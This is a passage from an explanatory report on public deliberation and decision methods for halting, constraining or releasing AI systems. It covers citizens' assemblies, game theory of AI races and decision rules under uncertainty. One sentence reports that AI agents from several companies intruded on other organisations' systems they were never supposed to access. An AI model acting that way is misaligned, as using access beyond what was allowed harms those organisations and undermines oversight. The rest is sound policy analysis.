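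The control groups help separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of the news. Suppose support for compulsory staff checks rose from 60% to 74% among participants, but also from 60% to 66% in the control group because of a scandal that week. The discussion would then account for about 8 of the 14 points.

The samples are large enough to detect only fairly big effects. If support for a proposal were 50% in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 9 points between the national groups' answers, and up to 18 points between the two Colorado groups' answers. Comparing each person's second answer with their first makes the estimate more precise, but people's answers are no longer independent once they have talked to each other. If the 202 participants met in groups of ten and answers within each group correlated at 0.1, they would provide only about as much information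 as 106 people who had never met.

Participants considered which duties should apply to companies that build or use these systems, so they discussed only how to constrain the systems, not whether to halt them. Someone who thought that no algorithm should decide who gets a flat could ask for strict duties, but not for the algorithm to be rejected. Stanford organised the poll to inform regulation. It was not part of Colorado's own lawmaking, and Stanford's account mentions no promise by the legislature to reply.

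### Six companies ask about AI agents

A month later, the lab ran another deliberative poll, the Industry-Wide Forum, with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Despite the name, the 503 participants were ordinary people from the United States and India, not industry delegates. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists two guiding questions: how people should use AI agents, and where users see the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that companies will keep deploying agents, so a general halt was not on the agenda.

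Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and nonprofits outside the companies, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. Some also answered participants' questions. Their involvement helps protect against one-sided facts, but it can't do much about questions that nobody asked.

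Participants supported agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. During the discussions, they became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as privacy protection or a rule that the user must approve the final action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and wanted agents to ask about their cultural norms rather than guess them from their location.

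Many participants seem to have been willing to move from halting AI to constraining it for particular uses, provided that the constraint worked, which they had to take on trust. Since then, agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have intruded on other organisations' systems, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. An approval button helps when an agent asks before it acts, but it helps less when the agent enters systems it was never supposed to access, so the same people might well answer differently now.

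It is hard to tell what the companies did with the answers. In their accounts of the forum, neither Meta nor Stanford names a product that any of the six companies changed, delayed or withdrew as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. Meta called the forum a possible blueprint for further collaboration. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a second forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider scope.

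Participants met on Stanford's AI-assisted online platform, which partly automated the moderation. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* investigates whether AI-assisted moderation can produce some of the same effects as meeting face to face. If it can, much larger groups could deliberate. In a debate about AI, though, some participants may reasonably want a human moderator.

### The Snohomish County assembly

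Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held a citizens' assembly on its government's use of AI over three weekends in May and June 2026. Reporters had found officials in the state using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. The county council had voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use an assembly, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026).

According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the organisers mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses and used a computer tool to select a representative group from the people who replied. They paid each member $500 and provided childcare, which made it easier for working parents to attend. One member was a software engineer who used AI every day, and another described herself as "very against AI".

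Accounts of the group's size differ. The League and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* say 40 residents. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), the fullest report, says 29, as does Sanford (2026) in *The Newsfeed*. The lower figure fits the voting better. Recommendations needed 80% support, and one failed with 79%, which matches 23 votes out of 29 but no possible number of votes out of 40.

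The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. Members wanted humans to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents, and an independent board to classify systems by risk and audit them. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article written partly with AI, adds that members wanted the county to test new systems in pilot projects before wider use. The proposal that got 79%, apparently one vote short of approval, would have had the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments.

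Accounts differ on whether halting was on the agenda. KNKX describes the county as wanting to know how it should use AI, "or if it should at all", but the League's question was only how it should. When members saw the list of AI tools the county already had, including licence-plate cameras and a system that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers, one wanted to know why the county had them at all. Another member, Hillary Moralez, had hoped to "just stop everything" but came to understand that this was "completely not an option". She may have been right about what the county would accept, in which case the assembly was about constraining the county's use of AI.

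Members discussed a conditional halt. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred a limit of about 5%. Either limit could miss the fault in the hospital example. If 2% of arriving patients are critically ill and the triage system ranks half of them too low, the fault adds only 1 percentage point to its overall error rate. A useful stopping rule for triage would have to count errors among the sickest patients separately.

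The organisers controlled the agenda in smaller ways too. Jessica Rhodes, another member, said the facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. The facilitators replied that they had to concentrate on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to add them as an appendix. That is better than leaving them out, but a council can ignore an appendix more easily than the main recommendations.

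The county executive kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members wrote rules for people they could not question. A council member thought this was a mistake. It seems possible to protect independence and still let members question staff, by having staff answer factual questions in public and then leave before members discuss what to recommend.

Members also acted out imaginary scenes, such as one in which a caller having a heart attack can't make an AI operator understand. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes theorists of deliberation for imagining citizens as coolly rational, and role-play at least makes room for fear and anger. But this scene could also tilt the result, since in Snohomish County humans still answer emergency calls and use AI only for prompts. A balanced exercise would also have included a caller who waits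 on hold because all the human operators are busy.

The council had agreed beforehand to receive and respond to the recommendations. The assembly presented its report on 8 July 2026. Council members told KNKX that they would take it seriously and consider turning recommendations into law. Richmond (2026) reports in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* that the council recognised the work that month. This recognition was a courtesy and did not require the council to adopt any of the 35 proposals.

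### Agreeing how to finish

An 80% rule protects members against narrow majorities, but it also favours whatever happens if a vote fails. If members are a random sample and don't change their minds, a proposal that 60% of the county supports has less than a 1% chance of getting the 24 votes it needs out of 29. One that 90% supports has about a 94% chance. When the county already uses a system, six members can keep it running if the proposal is to stop using it, or switch it off if the proposal is to continue.

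The organiser therefore has to set the default before anyone knows the result of the vote. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) builds this into a framework for governments that must choose a response to an AI system. The process has three stages, which the paper calls "spaces", each with different tasks and participants.

In the coordinative space, policymakers and representatives of the other parties agree on the rules. They set the mandate and deadline, choose the participants, appoint facilitators, and decide what counts as evidence and what to do if they can't reach consensus. For the triage system, the hospital would write down in this space that halting is allowed.

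The communicative space is for the wider discussion of how the system would affect society. It brings together policymakers, affected people, independent experts, the system's developers and "interpreters", who explain the technology and help affected people put their views into words. Fourie asks participants to judge how the system would affect people's capabilities, such as health and education, and opportunities, such as decent work. They judge whether the system clearly enables each one, clearly constrains it or has mixed effects, without giving scores. The organisers keep a log of the arguments.

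In the decision space, facilitators check that everyone followed the rules, and interpreters check that the record represents people fairly. The decision-makers may send the matter back for more discussion. Otherwise they apply the closing rule they agreed on at the start, which may be consensus, a majority or a fallback. They then publish the decision with their reasons and the unresolved disagreements.

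Suppose 40 people vote on the triage system, with 14 for halting it, 18 for constraining it and 8 for releasing it. No option has a majority. The hospital then halts the system if the fallback is to keep things as they are, but constrains it if the fallback is the option with the most votes. Once the votes are public, each side will find good reasons for the fallback that suits it.

A record of dissent can be useful long after the decision. Some of the 14 may have wanted to halt because they thought a fault was much more likely than 10%. If test results later proved them right, the hospital would know to reopen the question.

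Fourie proposes the framework without reporting a trial of it, and some of its choices look debatable. It recruits affected people by open invitation, which attracts those with the most time and the strongest feelings. Developers help write the rules and also sit in the decision space, whereas in a citizens' assembly they would normally give evidence and leave. Fourie focuses on benefits because he thinks existing regulation already concentrates on risk. He intends the framework to complement a risk assessment, and a hospital that used it alone could easily overlook the best reason to halt.

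### A global assembly and the stag hunt

A county can stop using a tool whatever its neighbours do, but a country that halts the development of advanced AI may worry that a rival will carry on. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that a global citizens' assembly could help with this problem.

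One argument starts from Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed within hours. On this view, agreement among chief executives isn't enough, because American companies compete with each other and the United States competes with China. "If we slow down, China wins" then becomes the standard objection to binding rules at home.

Landemore and Tang think this race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe such races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, but one who doubts that the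 others will stay will go for the hare.

The difference is easier to see with invented payoffs for one country. "Pacing" means slowing down enough to make the technology safe.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We pace | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

If the rival paces with probability q, pacing gives us 4q on average, and racing gives us 3q + 2(1 − q) = q + 2. Pacing is therefore better when q is above 2/3. Reliable inspection might make each side that confident the other will pace, in which case neither would need to be forced.

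If the payoff from racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing gives 3q + 2, which is more than 4q for every possible q. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so racing gives the higher payoff even if the rival is certain to pace. Inspection would help only if it led to a penalty for racing, such as losing access to advanced chips. So the argument depends heavily on whether leaders think a temporary lead is worth more than a shared slowdown.

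Some of their public statements point towards the 5. President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", Hendrix reports. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry also responded coolly, warning against fearmongering and "vicious competition". Amodei himself opposes democratic countries slowing down by more than America's lead over China. Such statements are only moderate evidence, since a government that would accept a mutual slowdown still has reason to sound unwilling while it negotiates.

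The payoff also depends on how dangerous people think the technology is. Suppose that winning the race is worth 5 if all goes well and −20 if it ends in catastrophe, with the other payoffs unchanged. Racing alone is worth less than 4 when the chance of catastrophe is above 4%. With these payoffs, the median sceptic in the 2023 forecasting study, who put the chance at 0.12%, would see a prisoner's dilemma, while the median concerned participant, who put it at 20%, would see a stag hunt. A better understanding of the risk might therefore increase cooperation as much as better inspection would.

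Trust is harder with more players. In a five-company version of the game above, a single defector ruins the slowdown for everyone. If each company is 90% sure that any given one of the others will keep to the deal, the chance that all four will is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is slightly too low for pacing to be worthwhile.

Landemore and Tang say that assurance needs verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, which covers part of the verification. But evaluators whom the companies bring in, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a competitor or a foreign government. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the leading companies and national governments. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale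 Before It's Too Late* suggests nearly the opposite, that the heads of the AI companies may be better placed than elected leaders to run a global deliberation. They do have the reach, but they would then be running a deliberation on whether their own companies should stop.

Selection by lot offers some independence, because nobody can lobby or threaten members before the draw. But members later go home to countries whose governments may have strong opinions about how they voted. Ordinary citizens also can't inspect a data centre. If Chinese officials don't trust an evaluator's report, a review by a hundred randomly chosen people may not change their minds. The assembly seems more useful for saying what level of risk people around the world would accept, which no team of evaluators has the standing to decide. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist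 AI Arms Race?*, note that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, with climate as its first subject, so an assembly on AI could build on that work.

### Speed, secrets and binding force

The Snohomish process took about a year from the council's vote to the final report, while OpenAI took about two months to replace the Astra update it had held back. If an assembly starts after a company has finished a model, the model could easily be off the market by the time the assembly gives its advice.

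*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post from August 2026, suggests convening citizens before an emergency to set limits on what officials may do, and again afterwards to review whether the officials acted legitimately. For the hospital, an assembly could decide in January that staff must switch off the triage system if it ranks more than a certain number of critically ill patients too low. A doctor could then switch it off at three in the morning without consulting anybody. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* adds that delay itself can help, since deliberation may slow decisions just enough for them to be legitimate and take safety into account. The delay helps only if the developer waits, as the Korean reactor builders did.

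Safety evidence may also be secret for good reasons. A detailed account of how a model broke into a computer network could help someone repeat the attack. But to decide how much risk is acceptable, members may only need to know that evaluators put the chance of a serious attack between 1% and 5%, and why the evaluators disagree. To check that the evaluators aren't hiding anything, a few members chosen by lot could promise confidentiality and question them in private. This would be feasible in a county but much harder in a global assembly, where governments would have to share security information with foreign citizens.

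Most assemblies can only make recommendations. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a way to give their choices some force without a general law. A randomly selected council of 100 Americans would train for three months and then serve for two years. Companies, researchers and the public would propose "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow, and the council would choose three. Companies could ignore the council's choices, but their models would not qualify for federal contracts that required one of the chosen constitutions.

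The council would decide how models should behave, not whether anyone should build them. The government could also refuse to buy a particular system that a council had voted to halt. The developer would lose a large customer but could still sell the system to everyone else.

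## Scoring the options against shared criteria

In multi-criteria decision analysis, a group scores every option on several criteria, gives each criterion a weight and adds up the weighted scores. This makes explicit how the group trades safety against speed, which a citizens' assembly's vote to constrain a system doesn't show. This additive method belongs to the family that health agencies use most, according to *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment*.

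### From estimates to totals

The group first agrees on the options and on criteria that capture the differences between them that people care about. Experts then estimate how each option performs. The estimates below for the triage system are invented, like the rest of the hospital example, and average over the 10% chance of a fault.

| Criterion | Halt | Constrain | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided (serious delays the system causes per year) | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
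| Benefit delivered (minutes off the average wait) | 0 | 18 | 60 |
| Fairness (extra minutes that patients who need an interpreter wait) | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Reversibility (days needed to go back to the old way of working) | 0 | 2 | 40 |

Nobody can add minutes to days, so the experts convert each row to a scale on which the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 100:

| Criterion | Halt | Constrain | Release |
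|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Benefit delivered | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Fairness | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Reversibility | 100 | 95 | 0 |

If one option scored lowest on every criterion, the group could drop it now, since no set of weights would make it win. Otherwise the stakeholders set the weights, and the total for option a is

V(a) = w₁s₁(a) + w₂s₂(a) + … + wₙsₙ(a)

where sᵢ(a) is the option's score on criterion i, wᵢ is the weight of that criterion, and the weights add up to 1. Finally, the group changes the scores and weights to see whether the ranking survives.

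### Swing weighting

Suppose the hospital asks people how important each criterion is, and they give seemingly reasonable weights of 30% each to harm and fairness and 20% each to benefit and reversibility. Halting then scores 80, constraint 54.7 and release 35. Halting wins only because of the fairness scores, even though the best and worst options on fairness are just two minutes apart. Converting to a 0–100 scale makes those two minutes look as large as the difference between ten serious delays and none.

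Swing weighting avoids this mistake by having stakeholders compare the improvements from worst to best on each criterion. They imagine a system that is as bad as the worst option on every criterion, then choose the criterion they would most like to raise to the level of the best option. They give that improvement 100 points and rate the others against it.

| Move from worst to best | Points | Weight |
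|---|---|---|
| From 10 serious delays a year to none | 100 | 50% |
| From no time saved to 60 minutes saved | 80 | 40% |
| From 40 days to an immediate return | 15 | 7.5% |
| From 12 extra minutes for interpreter patients to 10 | 5 | 2.5% |

Constraint now scores highest, at 68.6, ahead of halting at 60 and release at 41.3. The stakeholders may still care about fairness as much as safety, but they judged that these three options hardly differ in fairness. The UK government's guidance of May 2024, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, makes the same point about buying a family car. Safety matters a great deal to most buyers, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should have little weight in the choice.

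This result is fairly robust. Halting would overtake constraint only if the fairness move were worth more than 22 points, which would mean people thought two minutes mattered more than a fifth as much as ten serious delays.

In a less stable example from the guidance, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5, but C wins by 83 to 82.5 when the group moves ten percentage points of weight onto C's best criterion. The guidance's tables also appear to contain an error, because C scores 40 on the first criterion in the table of agreed scores but 80 in the tables that calculate the totals. With a score of 40, C would lose under both sets of weights, so this one cell would affect the result more than the disagreement over weights that the example was meant to test.

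The weights also depend on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a fourth option that makes interpreter patients wait 42 minutes longer. The fairness scale now runs from 42 minutes to 10, so its points should rise. If the hospital keeps the old 5 points, the original two-minute difference barely affects the totals. A group can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance. In *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020), for example, people value an improvement from "average" to the top 10% of organisations, whatever the options are.

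### Estimates from experts, values from everyone else

A common way to get the estimates is structured expert elicitation. Each expert first answers a precise question alone, so that nobody follows the most senior person. The experts give a low, a high and a best estimate, and say how confident they are that the true figure lies between the low and the high. A facilitator then shows them all the answers without names, they discuss their reasons, and each expert privately revises their estimates.

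Suppose four experts estimate how many serious delays a faulty system would cause in a year of full release, and their best estimates are 30, 40, 50 and 280. The average is 100 and the median is 45. Before choosing between them, the facilitator should find out why one expert said 280. She may have counted night-time patients whom the others forgot, or she may have misread the question. The discussion needn't produce agreement, as the AI forecasters who argued for eight weeks in 2023 showed.

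The best-known version is the Delphi method, in which experts answer in successive rounds. SHERPA, a European research project, ran a three-round Delphi study on the ethics of AI and big data from July 2019 to October 2020. Fifteen months is far too long for most release decisions, but a hospital that needs only a few numbers could finish its own study in a week or two.

Having experts estimate each option's effects and stakeholders weight the criteria separates beliefs from preferences, but not completely. Someone still has to decide to measure fairness by how long patients who need an interpreter wait, and a different measure, such as how often the system misranks people with a psychiatric diagnosis, could reverse the scores.

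Converting the estimates into scores also involves value judgments. Constraint scores 30 on benefit because 18 minutes is 30% of 60, but patients might find the first 18 minutes much more valuable than the last 18. The simple version in the UK guidance assumes that equal changes in an estimate matter equally. *Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (Coburn, Stirling and Bone, 2025) warns against this kind of direct conversion, because an extra pound means less to a millionaire than to someone who has only a hundred pounds.

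Being able to switch the system off quickly matters a lot if it turns out to be dangerous and almost not at all if it is sound, but the additive formula gives reversibility the same weight in both cases. The hospital could fix this by replacing two of the criteria with one, the harm the system would do before staff could switch it off. Before anyone set weights, engineers would have to explain to the stakeholders that the value of reversibility depends on how dangerous the system is.

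### Multicriteria mapping

Andy Stirling, a researcher at the University of Sussex, developed a version of the method that keeps disagreements visible. The STEPS Centre's *Multicriteria Mapping* dates it to 1997, when industry, government, academics and campaign groups worked together on the dispute over genetically modified food.

Participants are usually interviewed for two or three hours. They all appraise the same core options, but each can add others and chooses their own criteria. They then score every option twice on each criterion, once on pessimistic assumptions and once on optimistic ones, and explain what would lead to each score. A nurse might give staff checks 90 for safety if the department is fully staffed and 30 if it isn't, because tired people approve whatever is on the screen. Her explanation is probably more useful to the hospital than either score, since it suggests another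 option, which is to have the system switch itself off when too few nurses are on duty.

Participants set their weights last and see the ranking change as they do so. If the result looks wrong to them, they can go back and revise anything, as long as they explain why. They could therefore adjust the weights until a favourite wins, but Coburn and colleagues intend the calculation to help people explore their own views, not to serve as a proof. They regard averaging everyone's rankings into one final ranking as a misuse of the method.

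The largest application described in the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping* covered obesity policy. Between 2003 and 2006, researchers in nine European countries interviewed more than 180 people about 12 strategies, from food labelling to transport planning. Such a study can show that an option does well from nearly every point of view, or that it ranks first only among people with a particular interest. A hospital board that ran one would still have to make the decision itself.

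### The kidney trial

British researchers combined this kind of scoring with citizens' panels in a trial on the "kidney gap", the shortage of donor kidneys. *Deliberative mapping* (Burgess, Stirling and colleagues, 2007) describes how citizens and specialists appraised the same options under the same procedure. Both the specialists and the citizens, who worked in four groups, chose their own criteria and used the paired scores of multicriteria mapping to express uncertainty. The two sides also met to question each other.

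In this trial the specialists had to disclose their criteria and weights, just as the citizens did, whereas an ordinary citizens' assembly doesn't ask experts to write down their own values. Burgess and colleagues report that the participants agreed on some judgements and stayed divided on others. Agreement is quite informative, because an option that ranks well under several different sets of criteria doesn't depend on one group's values for its rank.

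Disagreement is harder to interpret when participants choose their own criteria, since two rankings can differ because of the scores, the weights or the criteria. If everyone had used the same criteria, the researchers could have combined the specialists' scores with the citizens' weights to see whether the scores or the weights caused the difference. That comparison is much harder with open criteria, although the written reasons help.

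The researchers who designed the method also wrote this assessment of it, so an outside evaluation would be stronger evidence. The two sides also remain unequal even when they follow the same procedure. A transplant surgeon has spent years thinking about kidneys, while a citizen may have started learning about them a few weeks earlier and may defer to the surgeon on questions that are really about values.

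### Uses in AI

There seems to be no published case of a group using the full method to decide whether to halt, constrain or release an AI system. The University of Sussex's reading list on multicriteria mapping includes studies of GM crops, hydrogen, nanotechnology and geoengineering, but none of AI. The list is only a selection, and a company could easily have done such an analysis without publishing it.

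Some work comes close to this kind of scoring. *Evaluating AI adoption challenges in healthcare using a Multi-Criteria Decision-Making approach* ranks the barriers to adopting predictive AI, which is useful mainly to someone who has already decided to adopt it. *The Design-Driven Innovation Path of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* recommends multi-criteria analysis for choosing among medical AI projects. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) addresses deployment more directly, using the example of AI that helps radiologists look for cancer. It separates the patients, who are supposed to benefit, from the clinicians and medical facilities that make the decision and must also consider lawsuits and press coverage. It offers a framework for comparing these parties' interests but doesn't report stakeholders scoring a real system.

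*Participation Interfaces for Human-Centered AI* (McGregor, 2022) describes how a computed ranking was used in a real prize competition, worth $5 million, for AI projects. More than 30 judges ranked the entries they had reviewed, and a program looked for the overall order that best fitted their rankings. A smaller panel then moved teams up or down, and the program showed how far each change departed from the judges' views. The panel advanced most, but not all, of the teams the program had selected. A hospital board could likewise depart from its totals when it had a reason it was willing to publish.

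### False precision, sponsors and catastrophes

A score of 68.6 rests on guesses about harm and on people's feelings about waiting times, even though it looks like a measurement. Ranges make this clearer. The next table shows each option's total in swing points relative to halting, both when the system is sound and when it is faulty. It counts each serious delay as 10 points, the rate that the stakeholders' answers imply.

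| Option | If sound | If faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | 0 |
| Constrain | +18 | +8 |
| Release | +63 | −938 |

Constraint is slightly better than halting in both cases, while release is either much better than both or much worse. The single totals of 68.6, 60 and 41.3 did not show this. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they leave out uncertainty in the estimates and assume that the hundredth delay matters no more than the first.

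Critics also worry that whoever pays for the analysis will choose the criteria. Suppose the developer adds "innovation", on which release scores 100 and the other options score 0, and persuades the group to give it 60 points. Release then wins with 54.8, against 52.8 for constraint, even though no estimate of harm has changed. Such manipulation is harder when participants bring their own criteria. The hospital could also collect criteria from all the parties before anyone sees a score, and publish the totals with and without the disputed ones. These measures work less well against a sponsor who controls the list of options. Coburn and colleagues therefore let participants add options, but these are hard to compare because other participants haven't scored them.

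The objection about catastrophes is to the additive formula itself, which lets enough of one benefit make up for any amount of harm. Under the hospital's weights, cutting the average wait by 7.5 minutes offsets one serious delay, so a fast enough system could justify any number of serious delays. Many people would accept such an exchange for minor injuries but refuse it for deaths or a risk of human extinction.

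The usual reply is to set hard limits and score only the options that meet them. Coburn and colleagues call these limits "principles", and a participant can use one to rule out an option whatever its other scores. Some economists consider such absolute judgements irrational. The manual compares them to the ordering of words in a dictionary, where a word that starts with A comes before one that starts with B no matter which letters follow. That ordering is coherent, and people can rank options in the same way.

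*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) models each stakeholder as judging proposals by their own yardstick and rejecting any that fall below their minimum standard. Approval procedures often work this way already. Stakeholders only have to say whether a proposal is acceptable, often by comparing it with the system already in use, which is much easier than weighting every criterion. Bachmann and colleagues propose that people agree on the measures and binding targets before the developer finishes the system. For software that filters job applications, one target might be a maximum level of bias.

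People still make a trade-off when they choose a limit. If the hospital allows at most 20 serious delays a year from a faulty system, release fails because it would cause 100, and constraint passes because it would cause 1. If the hospital allows none, constraint fails too, and patients would wait 18 minutes longer on average than under constraint, to avoid a 10% chance of one serious delay a year.

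## Rules for choosing when the probabilities are uncertain

The hospital's scores all assumed a 10% chance of a fault. If nobody can defend that number, the parties need a rule that works with a range of probabilities, or with none at all. Decision theorists have proposed several, and the rules can conflict even when only one party is choosing. Four common ones give the developer three different answers:

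| Option | If sound | If faulty | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Expected value at 10% | Lowest expected value, 5% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrain | 30 | −10 | −10 | 70 | 26 | 14 |
| Release | 100 | −200 | −200 | 200 | 70 | −20 |
| **Choice** | | | Halt | Constrain | Release | Constrain |

### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The developer can't lose anything by halting, but could lose 10 by constraining the system and 200 by releasing it, so it halts. To apply the rule, the developer doesn't need to know the probabilities or how much worse one outcome is than another, only which of the worst outcomes is least bad. The rule makes most sense for someone who couldn't recover from a loss.

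Maximin's best-known failure is that it ignores everything except each option's worst outcome. If constraining the system earned the developer 30 million when the system was sound and lost only 10 million when it was faulty, maximin would still lead to a halt. The economist John Harsanyi illustrated this objection in the 1970s with a New Yorker who is offered a much better job in Chicago. Under maximin, she must refuse it because the plane might crash on the way. Defenders mostly reply that they recommend the rule only in special conditions, discussed below under the precautionary principle.

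Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each option with the one that would have been best in hindsight. If the system is sound, release is best, and halting falls short of it by 100 and constraint by 70. If the system is faulty, halting is best, and constraint falls short of it by 10 and release by 200. The largest shortfalls are 100 for halting, 70 for constraint and 200 for release, so the developer constrains the system, the option with the smallest of the three. Unlike maximin, this rule counts a missed benefit as a loss.

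The problem is that adding an option nobody would take can change the choice. Suppose the developer could also publish the system's weights, with a payoff of 250 if the system is sound and −500 if it is faulty. The largest regret from publishing is 500, so the developer rejects it. But the best payoff from a sound system is now 250, which raises the largest regret from halting to 250 and from constraint to 220. The largest regret from release is still 200, so the developer now chooses release.

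When a developer decides alone, it seems fair for a longer list of options to affect the developer's regret, because a missed chance is a real loss. But in a group, anyone who wanted release could get it by proposing an extreme fourth option, so the parties would have to agree on the list of options before they calculate anything.

### Expected value and ranges of probability

The usual argument for maximizing expected value is that gains and losses average out over many decisions. This argument is weaker for a developer that sells one triage system to fifty hospitals than for a company that makes many independent decisions, because a hidden fault in the system could cause losses at all fifty hospitals at once.

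Under deep uncertainty, the rule's main problem is that it needs a probability nobody has. The developer would release the system at a 26% chance of a fault and constrain it at 28%, and evidence is unlikely to distinguish the two. The standard reply draws on Savage's later proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising expected value with some set of probabilities. A developer that halts, for example, acts as if the chance of a fault were above 75%, and it might as well state that figure so that other people can dispute it.

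Daniel Ellsberg challenged those consistency conditions in 1961 with a thought experiment. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which makes sense only if they expect fewer than 30 black balls. The same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which implies that they expect fewer than 30 yellow balls. These expectations can't both be right, because the black and yellow balls add up to 60. Some decision theorists call this pattern a mistake, while others think it is reasonable to prefer a known chance to an unknown one.

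People who take the second view can use imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief by a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. Suppose the developer knows only that the chance of a fault is between 5% and 40%. It can calculate each option's lowest expected value within that range and choose the option with the highest of these. For constraint and release, the lowest value comes at 40%, where constraint is worth 14 and release −20, so the developer constrains the system. This rule becomes ordinary expected value if the range shrinks to one point, and maximin if it widens to 0–100%.

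Only the top of the range affects the developer's choice. A range from 0 to 40% would also lead to constraint, but one from 5% to 25% would lead to release, and one from 5% to 80% would lead to a halt. Whoever sets the upper limit therefore has much control over the decision. The developer could also give some weight to the best case, but then it has to choose the weight. In this example, it would constrain the system if it gave the worst case more than about 63% of the weight, and otherwise release it.

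A more modest rule keeps every option that is best at some probability in the range. Release is best if the chance of a fault is up to about 27%, and constraint is best from there to 40%, so the rule keeps both and rules out halting. It doesn't settle which of the two the developer should choose, but it does show that anyone with the developer's payoffs who argues for a halt must first argue that the chance of a fault could be above 40%.

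### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for finding an option that does tolerably well across many scenarios, even if it is rarely the best. Analysts list the options, generate many possible futures, and calculate how each option performs in each one. They then look for what the failures have in common and redesign the options to avoid them.

Suppose the developer is unsure about the chance of a fault and also about what releasing a faulty system would cost it. Three values for each give nine scenarios, with these expected values:

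| Chance of a fault | Constrain | Release, faulty system costs 100 | Release, costs 200 | Release, costs 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28 | 90 | 85 | 45 |
| 20% | 22 | 60 | 40 | −120 |
| 40% | 14 | 20 | −20 | −340 |

If the developer wants at least 10 points, constraint achieves this in all nine scenarios, release in six and halting in none. Release is better than constraint in those six, but in the other three it loses up to 340 points.

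The failures all involve a cost of 200 or more, so the developer might buy insurance that limits its loss to 100. Ignoring the premium, release would then be better for the developer than constraint at every chance of a fault in the table. Patients would still lose 1000 if the system were faulty, so an option can be robust for one party only because another party bears the loss.

Critics point out that the analysts choose the scenarios and the pass mark. With a pass mark of 15 instead of 10, constraint and release would each pass in six scenarios. Counting scenarios also treats them as equally likely, which is itself a claim about probability. Users of the method can answer that they mainly want to learn when a plan fails, and the insurance example shows that this can be useful without counting passes. Ziosi and colleagues note that planners use the method widely for climate and disaster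 risks, but that its suitability for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) is largely untested.

### The precautionary principle

People call several different rules the "precautionary principle". Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under this rule, the developer can't argue that staff checks can wait because nobody has proved that the triage system has a fault. But the hospital could accept this rule and still halt, constrain or release the system.

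A strong version of the precautionary principle forbids any option that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this forbids everything. If the hospital halts a sound system, a patient may die in a queue that the system would have shortened. This risk is easy to miss in the hospital example because the value of today's situation is set at zero, although nobody has proved that today's method of sorting patients is safe either. Sunstein is right that the strong version, taken literally, rules out halting, constraining and releasing the system.

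A defender of the principle could apply it only to new activities, so that halting is always allowed. She would then have to explain why a death caused by the new system matters more than a death in the old system's queue. Some moral philosophers think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, but a hospital already has a duty to the people in its waiting room.

The principle also escapes the objection if it states how bad a harm must be and how much evidence of it there must be. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers such a version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Building on John Rawls, he recommends maximin when four conditions hold:

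- The decision-makers have no reliable information about the probabilities.
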